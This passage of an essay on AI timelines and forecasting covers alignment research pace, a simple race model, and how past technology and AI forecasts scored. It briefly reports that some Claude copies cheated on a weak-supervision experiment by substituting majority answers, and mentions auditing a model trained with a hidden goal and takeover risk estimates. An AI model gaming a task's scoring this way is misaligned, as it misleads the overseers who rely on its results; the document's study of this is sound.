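The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously. If each has the same small chance of finding a proof, a conjecture from 1950 should be proved much faster than one from 1750. Hisano and Sornette concluded that this growth hides the true distribution of times to proof, and that the data are too few and too unstable for a meaningful forecast.

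Taken at face value, these rates imply a 7–10% chance that a problem of this kind will be solved in the next ten years. Alignment research has grown quickly from a small base, so even by the same logic, the rate for alignment should be rising.

### What the AI proofs of 2026 do to the base rate

In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, by Retraction Watch's count. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were about 9% of the batch. At the old rate of 1% a year, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to solve that share. The comparison is rough, because some of the 372 are only partial results and the 4,000 did not come from Wikipedia's famous conjectures. But in May an OpenAI model also disproved a famous conjecture, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which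 had been open since 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

The old rates evidently measured how fast human mathematicians work, and they stopped applying when AI models started doing the work. But replacing them with 9% per batch would be a mistake, because a new model quickly solves the problems within its reach, and running it again on the rest may achieve little until a better one arrives. Calendar time is therefore a poor unit for this kind of progress, and a forecaster would do better to ask how many problems each improvement in the models brings within reach.

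Alignment may not benefit in the same way. A conjecture has an exact statement, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof of it, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. When Wentworth lists what he means by confusion, he starts with not knowing the most important questions to ask. Parts of his programme are ordinary theorems, and AI could probably prove those quickly now. That would save him little time if most of the eight years was for finding out which theorems matter and whether they describe real neural networks.

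### Research that has to happen in order

In 2022, Nate Soares distinguished parallel research, which can be split among many people who needn't wait for one another, from serial research, in which each idea depends on the one before. Extra help speeds up parallel work more than serial work. He suspected that alignment needs more serial work than capabilities do, so a larger alignment budget couldn't make up for the years lost if AGI came sooner.

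Suppose a problem needs ten years of serial work and 10,000 person-years of parallel work. If the serial part comes first, the total time is:

**years = serial years + parallel person-years / number of workers**

| Workers | Serial part | Parallel part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 people | 10 years | 1 year | 11 years |
| 1 million AI copies at human speed | 10 years | 4 days | about 10 years |
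| 10,000 AI copies at ten times human speed | 1 year | 5 weeks | 1.1 years |

Extra copies soon stop helping, while faster thinking speeds up both parts. That weakens Soares's point if AI researchers run much faster than people, but doesn't remove it, because some steps take a fixed amount of time however fast anyone thinks. If two of the ten serial years are spent training models and watching how they behave over months of use, the figure in the last row rises from 1.1 years to 2.9.

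*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* applies this to AI research assistants. It argues that if some necessary alignment work is very hard to speed up in calendar time, assistants that help everyone will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and it is hard to see how they could do more good than harm.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Companies are counting on such assistants anyway. The Superalignment team's plan has outlasted the team, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, calls it the closest thing to a plan that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have.

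Early experiments show why the plan is attractive and where it could fail. In July 2025 Anthropic tested AI agents on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate attempts, the rate rose to 42%. An auditor could use agents at that level for help but could not rely on them to clear a model.

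In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much stronger result on weak supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

1. Two human researchers spent seven days on the best known methods and reached 0.23.
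2. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in all, at a cost of around $18,000. They shared their findings and reached 0.97.
3. The best method scored 0.94 when Anthropic tried it on mathematics, and 0.47 on coding.
4. Anthropic then tried it in the training of one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement.

Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model use that answer instead of learning from the teacher. People caught this because the work was scored and they understood what the score was supposed to measure.

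The experiment suited AI researchers well because it consisted of many short trials that could run in parallel, and each produced a numerical result. Research on whether a model will behave once it can take over has no comparable number, and attempts at less clearly defined alignment research, such as Arcadia Impact's, have so far been hard to evaluate.

The main objection to the plan is that someone has to tell good alignment research from work that only looks good, and the people who need the help may not be able to. Leike replies that checking research is usually easier than doing it. Wentworth expects people's own understanding to be the bottleneck, because they will need it to tell "slop from actual progress". He therefore intends to keep working on foundations until very late.

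Producing more research doesn't make the accepted research more reliable. Suppose five in every 100 AI proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. They then accept 4.5 sound proposals and 19 unsound ones, so an accepted proposal has only a 19% chance of being sound. With 1,000 proposals, the reviewers have ten times as much to read, and the chance is still 19%. It rises only if the proposals or the reviewers improve. Mathematics avoids this problem because the proof checker Lean practically never accepts a false proof.

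### The race as arithmetic

Whether alignment will be ready in time depends on two dates. The simplest model gives each a constant hazard rate. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which a solution to alignment arrives, and *c* the yearly rate for AI that would be dangerous without one. Assume the two are independent:

1. In any short interval, the chance that alignment arrives is proportional to *a*, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives is proportional to *c*.
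2. If neither arrives, the race is exactly where it was before, because the rates haven't changed.
3. So only the interval in which something finally happens matters, and alignment's share of the chances in it is *a* out of *a* + *c*.

**chance that alignment comes first = *a* / (*a* + *c*)**

With rates of 5% and 30% a year, the chance is 5/35, or about 14%.

Only the ratio counts, so halving the rate of dangerous progress helps exactly as much as doubling the rate of alignment progress. A pause of *T* years works differently. Alignment fails to arrive during the pause with probability *e* to the power −*aT*, and then the old race resumes:

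**chance with a pause = 1 − *e*⁻ᵃᵀ × *c* / (*a* + *c*)**

| Change | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Alignment research goes twice as fast | 25% |
| Dangerous progress goes half as fast | 25% |
| Dangerous progress stops for six months | 16% |
| Dangerous progress stops for ten years | 48% |
| It stops for six months, and AI raises *a* to 100% a year during that time | 48% |

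The last two rows correspond roughly to two plans that Alexander (2026) compares in *Against SURA*. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. In Plan C, which is for a world that can't agree on a pause, the companies that care most about alignment build up a lead of perhaps two or six months over the rest, then spend it on alignment research using AI just short of superintelligence. Alexander prefers Plan A but wants people to keep Plan C ready.

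In this model, six months of alignment research can match ten years only because AI makes the research 20 times as productive. If reviewers can't tell which results are sound, Plan C is close to the 16% row.

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate where people should put their money and effort, and end up agreeing on much of it. The formula can't settle that question because it leaves out the money and effort each change would take. It also assumes that everyone knows when alignment has been solved. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to track risk as a separate factor from safety progress and the ability to hold back. A company that wrongly thinks it has solved alignment will go ahead as if it had won the race.

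Forecasters publish figures that imply a value for *c*. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same outcome more than 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if nobody slows down.

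| Forecaster | Implied *c* | Alignment first if *a* is 5% | If *a* is 1%, as for old conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 11% a year | 32% | 9% |
| Kokotajlo | at least 33% a year | at most 13% | at most 3% |
| Christiano | 41% a year | 11% | 2% |

None of them believes the rate is constant. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, much later than a constant 11% a year would suggest. Nobody has evidence for any particular value of *a* either, so the table mainly shows that a disagreement about capabilities can matter as much as one about alignment.

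Automation breaks the assumption of independence. AI that can do alignment research can very probably do capability research too, so both rates rise together. If AI makes both ten times faster, the chance that alignment comes first is still 14%, but the average time until either arrives falls from about three years to three and a half months. If capabilities speed up tenfold and alignment only threefold, as Soares's argument would suggest, the chance falls to 5%. If alignment speeds up tenfold and capabilities threefold, it rises to 36%. Companies have some control over the relative speeds, because they choose what their AI researchers work on.

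If the solution to alignment is most likely to come from AI that is itself nearly dangerous, alignment will rarely be solved years before dangerous AI arrives. The outcome then depends on how long developers can stay at the nearly dangerous level, and on whether anyone can check the AI's alignment work during that time.

### Whether alignment is on schedule

Christiano expects alignment to be solved only during the intelligence explosion, if at all. He led alignment research at OpenAI before founding his own centre and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find the answer. Häggström reports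 him as adding that things will probably end badly if AI doesn't come up with something clever that people haven't thought of.

He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. These figures are roughly consistent, since half of a one-in-three chance is about 17%. In a public lecture that month, he declined to give a number and told the audience the danger was plausible enough to prepare for, whether they put it at 5% or 90%.

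Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argues that if a rival can steal a nearly finished superintelligence, a company that sees its own models going wrong can't stop without risking that the rival finishes first. In terms of the formula, poor security prevents the company from lowering *c* when doing so would help most.

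Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in November because they thought alignment was behind, and they want an international agreement to follow the pause. They think that letting a misaligned Superhuman AI Researcher design its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They published no date for solving alignment, but their scenario *AI 2040* suggests how long they think it should take. In Rodriguez and Cox's description, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent solving alignment.

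Both judgements changed mainly because the expected date for capabilities moved. Neither Christiano nor the AI Futures Project reported that alignment research had slowed. A plan that needs ten years was on schedule when AGI looked 15 years away, but it is far too late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives next year. Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that soon. He also warns against plans that fail if it takes longer.

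Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether alignment requires a finished theory. Today's models are mostly rather nice to people, and the two differ over how much evidence this provides about AI that vastly outnumbers and outthinks humans. If good behaviour carries over to much stronger systems, alignment could be further along than any of these schedules assume.

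## How technology and AI forecasts have scored

How much to trust Kokotajlo's or Erdil's dates depends partly on how well people have forecast technology before. Most arguments about this are anecdotal, as Muehlhauser complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Supporters of long-range forecasting cite a few predictions that look prescient, while skeptics cite a few that failed badly. A few researchers have instead collected old forecasts and scored every one.

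### Marking old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% counted as accurate. Business computers and satellite television were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion were near the bottom.

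Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean they expected about 90–95% of the claims to come true, which would make them badly overconfident.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to steadily rising capability and falling costs in those two areas, which were already under way by 1967. If so, Kahn and Wiener succeeded where they could extend a trend. But nobody forecast the same 100 innovations by another method, so we have nothing to compare their results with.

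Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasting methods in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by at most 30% of the forecast's length, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 had to come true between 1994 and 2006. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the longer ones had wider windows.

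Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates in that study. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen at all, much as Tsiolkovsky had with spaceflight. The study doesn't test theory-based forecasting, though, because "quantitative" covers any method that uses numbers, including plain trend lines.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti's own study produced a far higher score. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology already existed anywhere in the world as at least a fully tested system. The forecasts averaged 0.76 out of 1. Those about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

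Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for anything that arrived by 2020, so a technology that arrived 15 years early still counted as correct. Some of the forecasts were also easy. A book published in 2000 predicted that mortar rounds would be precision-guided, but the Swedish army had already introduced a guided mortar round in the 1990s. Nobody asked ordinary officers in 1995 to judge the same 81 statements, and they might have scored 76% too.

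Kott and Perconti's study also contains the closest thing to a test of forecasting from theory. Michael O'Hanlon made 33 of the statements, based on his own analysis of the science behind each weapon. Kott and Perconti published no scores by author because they thought it would be unfair to compare him with a novelist.

Luke Muehlhauser hoped studies like these would show how far a grant-maker could rely on its own long-range forecasts, but he learned very little from them. Old forecasts often can't be scored. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and usually nobody had planned to check whether the forecasts were right.

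The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments avoid most of these faults, but they mainly cover politics and short periods. Most questions in the project that made superforecasters famous covered one to six months. An earlier Tetlock project asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues published long-range results in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects, but it's hard to tell in advance which ones.

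### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasts of costs are easier to score than forecasts of inventions, because costs were recorded every year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting to test several formulas on cost and production records for 62 technologies. They went back to successive years in each record, fitted the formulas to the data available by then, and measured how far each formula's forecasts were from the later costs.

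The two best formulas were:

- **Moore's law**, in a general form: cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law**: cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright found this pattern in aircraft factories in the 1930s.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind", in the words of the abstract that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes.

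Wright's law is closer to a theory, because it gives a cause: people get better at making something by making more of it. But if production grows steadily, the two laws make the same forecast:

1. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to total production to the power −*w*.
2. Suppose total production multiplies by *G* every year.
3. Cost then multiplies by *G* to the power −*w* every year. That is a constant yearly percentage, which is Moore's law.

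If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every three years, both laws predict that the cost will fall by about 7% a year. Their predictions differ only when growth in production speeds up or stalls. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two laws' errors were nearly always in the same direction and of similar size.

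Knowing the cause of progress therefore added little accuracy in ordinary years. It matters more when the cause changes, as it did for fusion when governments stopped paying for bigger tokamaks. AI forecasters can also extrapolate from either a cause or the date. A scaling law relates progress to computation, much as Wright's law relates it to production, while a trend line through benchmark scores relates progress to the date, as Moore's law does.

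Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be, and checked the answer on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which drifts downwards while each year adds a random shock. In the simplest version, where one year's shock has no bearing on the next:

1. Shocks of typical size *K* will keep arriving. Over *t* future years they add *K*²*t* to the variance of the forecast.
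2. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past years, and that estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Projecting it forward *t* years multiplies the error by *t*, which adds *K*²*t*²/*m*.
3. The typical error is the square root of the sum.

**typical error = *K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)**

With ten years of data and shocks of about 10% a year, a five-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.3, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 2.2. For a technology whose cost falls 10% a year, a factor of 2.2 equals more than seven years of decline. Shocks cause most of the error over short periods, but over long periods it comes mainly from uncertainty about the growth rate, which was also the problem with Cotra's forecast.

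In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared these formulas with experts' forecasts for six energy technologies and found the formulas more accurate. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, notes that every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

This is good evidence that a measured trend can beat an expert's opinion, but all of it concerns products that people were already making and selling. Moore's and Wright's laws can help a forecaster estimate how fast the supply of something will grow, but not whether a machine that doesn't exist yet will work or how much of any resource it will need.

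### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Some pioneers of AI made forecasts that were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. On a generous reading this happened in 1996, when a program proved a 1930s conjecture in algebra, and on a strict reading it took until 2026. Simon also wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

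Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for a pattern in a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 implied a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range.

Experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed gave similar waiting times. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespans could be estimated picked a date within five years of their own expected death, so the data did not support the popular joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

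Armstrong and Sotala weren't surprised that expertise made no visible difference to AI forecasts, because people become good judges when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI for 2040 gets none. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", meaning work that mostly needs time and money, from insight. Project managers can forecast grind reasonably well. People who predict that AI will arrive when computers reach some speed assume the whole problem is grind, and many of them never argued that no new insight was needed.

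The database gives good reason to distrust a date based only on an expert's intuition, but it can't show that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so only predictions that were too early could have failed by then. A prediction of 2100 may turn out to be much further off than a prediction of 2000, but it can't fail until AI arrives or the century ends.

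### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters can predict that AI will reach a milestone later than it actually does. The best test of this began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute started a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialized in AI and others in subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and had incentives to be accurate (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023).

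By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored higher on three standard tests, including MMLU, than both groups had forecast.

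The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had estimated the probability of nearly the same event in late 2021, while arguing at length about whether AI would progress smoothly or in jumps. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, gave it less than 8%. Yudkowsky, who thought trends were a poor guide to sudden advances, gave it more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' by at least seven to one, and over Christiano's by at least two to one. The superforecasters also had nearly a year more evidence than either of them.

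This slightly favors people with theories of AI over people with a general talent for forecasting. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had calculated his figure from a theory, and both thought the medal unlikely. A ratio of two to one is about as much evidence as a single toss landing heads gives that a coin has two heads.

The tournament also asked for long-range forecasts, and these are not very consistent with each other. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070. Their median for the same event by 2100 was 3%, though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. Their median date for a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a suspicious judge, was 2060, while the experts' was 2046.

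### Researchers' surveys and Metaculus

Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers once looked very accurate and now look very inaccurate. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers seven years later and found the median forecast too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers had expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

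Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people. This time, nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and passed five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away. They also forecast that AI would beat top poker players in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019.

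Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. Scott Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. A researcher who always answers "six years" would be right in 2016 about a milestone reached in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022.

Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. It happened in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the median.

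Metaculus forecasters, who get a score for every question that resolves, have done better. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which they easily beat Laplace's rule. Their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI (0.88 points, compared with 1.25 overall), though those questions may have been harder.

The forecasters' date for AGI can't be scored yet, but it moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, and it was 2033 again in February 2026. After GPT-3 came out, the date on an easier version of the question had already fallen by about twenty years, then drifted most of the way back. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model that performed roughly as the scaling laws implied it would.

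Good forecasters change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to give AGI by 2040 a higher probability next year, they should give it that probability now. Anyone who already trusted the scaling laws in 2020 had little reason to change their forecast in April 2022, so the Metaculus forecasters could have avoided one of their largest revisions by relying on theory.

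### The scores for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would do that year. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
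| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The one clear overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, and may be partly explained by faulty tests that rejected correct answers. The big surprise was revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in a year. Even these AI enthusiasts had expected only about half of what the companies earned.

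Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, looked at a wider range of forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. He thinks that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

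Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but his forecasts were still too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his range of uncertainty and two as misses, both much too slow.

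He gives two reasons. Capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same kind of improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

The *AI 2027* scenario scored better than most. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each measure had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so a change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six would count as 50%. By early 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%, and Todd later put it at 70–90%.

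The scenario, published in April 2025, placed superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and arrive at the end of 2028. But the pace could change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computation and staff to add about a year, though METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggested the opposite.

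The authors graded their own scenario, and some of the grades depend on debatable choices. For example, the time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The results behind the single figure also vary widely. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast in 2025, while its valuation lagged well behind. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

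The scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts, so they should have expected progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace. METR's assessment showed that their later model instead predicted progress that was too slow.

### Why the pioneers were early and recent forecasters late

AI forecasts evidently have no constant bias to correct for. Simon and Newell expected computers to prove important theorems decades before they did, and the researchers of 2024 expected nearly the same achievement decades too late. Technology forecasts in general have no constant bias either, since Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come later than forecast as earlier.

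Alexander's explanation covers both errors, because a waiting time chosen because it sounds right will be too short when progress is slow and too long when it is fast. The pioneers also had nothing to measure and couldn't have known how much computation their machines lacked, whereas a forecaster in 2025 had several years of benchmark scores and reliable data on training runs. Forecasters who used those data closely, as on FrontierMath in the 2025 survey, sometimes did very well.

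But the evidence that recent forecasters underestimate the pace of progress is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because the misses aren't independent. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% ranges for ten benchmarks. All ten would miss one time in ten billion if they were independent, but one time in ten if they all depended on whether the faster trend of 2024 continued. Most of the scores from 2025 and 2026 depend on that one trend, which did continue.

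Selection is also a problem, because people who write about bad forecasts tend to pick milestones that AI has passed, and slow areas get less attention. In 2016, for example, the researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021 and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. When Alexander checked in 2023, AI could do neither.

None of these questions was about transformative AI, and this is the most serious limit on what the scores show. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A superforecaster who predicted benchmark scores badly could still be right that explosive economic growth is unlikely this century. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, the two groups can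 agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much such scores matter. A year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, and even ten years of results couldn't if the benchmarks leave out the hard part of real work.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best are specialised systems from forecasting start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. AI systems are also faster and cheaper than a team of superforecasters, which takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

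AI forecasters have been no better than human forecasters at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI solved one in September.

Decisions about AI also need conditional forecasts. A government considering a pause wants to know how the danger would change if it paused. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best human forecasters.

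Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes the outcome. If countries tend to pause only after a frightening accident, pauses will coincide with danger whether or not they reduce it. To test whether AI forecasters can tell correlation from causation, the institute is using a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

Developers can't easily test a model's long-range forecasts on past events. If they ask it in 2026 to predict 2020 from what people knew in 2000, its training data already covers 2020. AI systems have forecast well on questions that resolve soon, often in fields with long records of similar events. Human superforecasters were also strong on such questions before AI progress surprised them. Anyone could collect thousands of twenty-year forecasts from these systems today for very little money, but nobody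 could score them until 2046.
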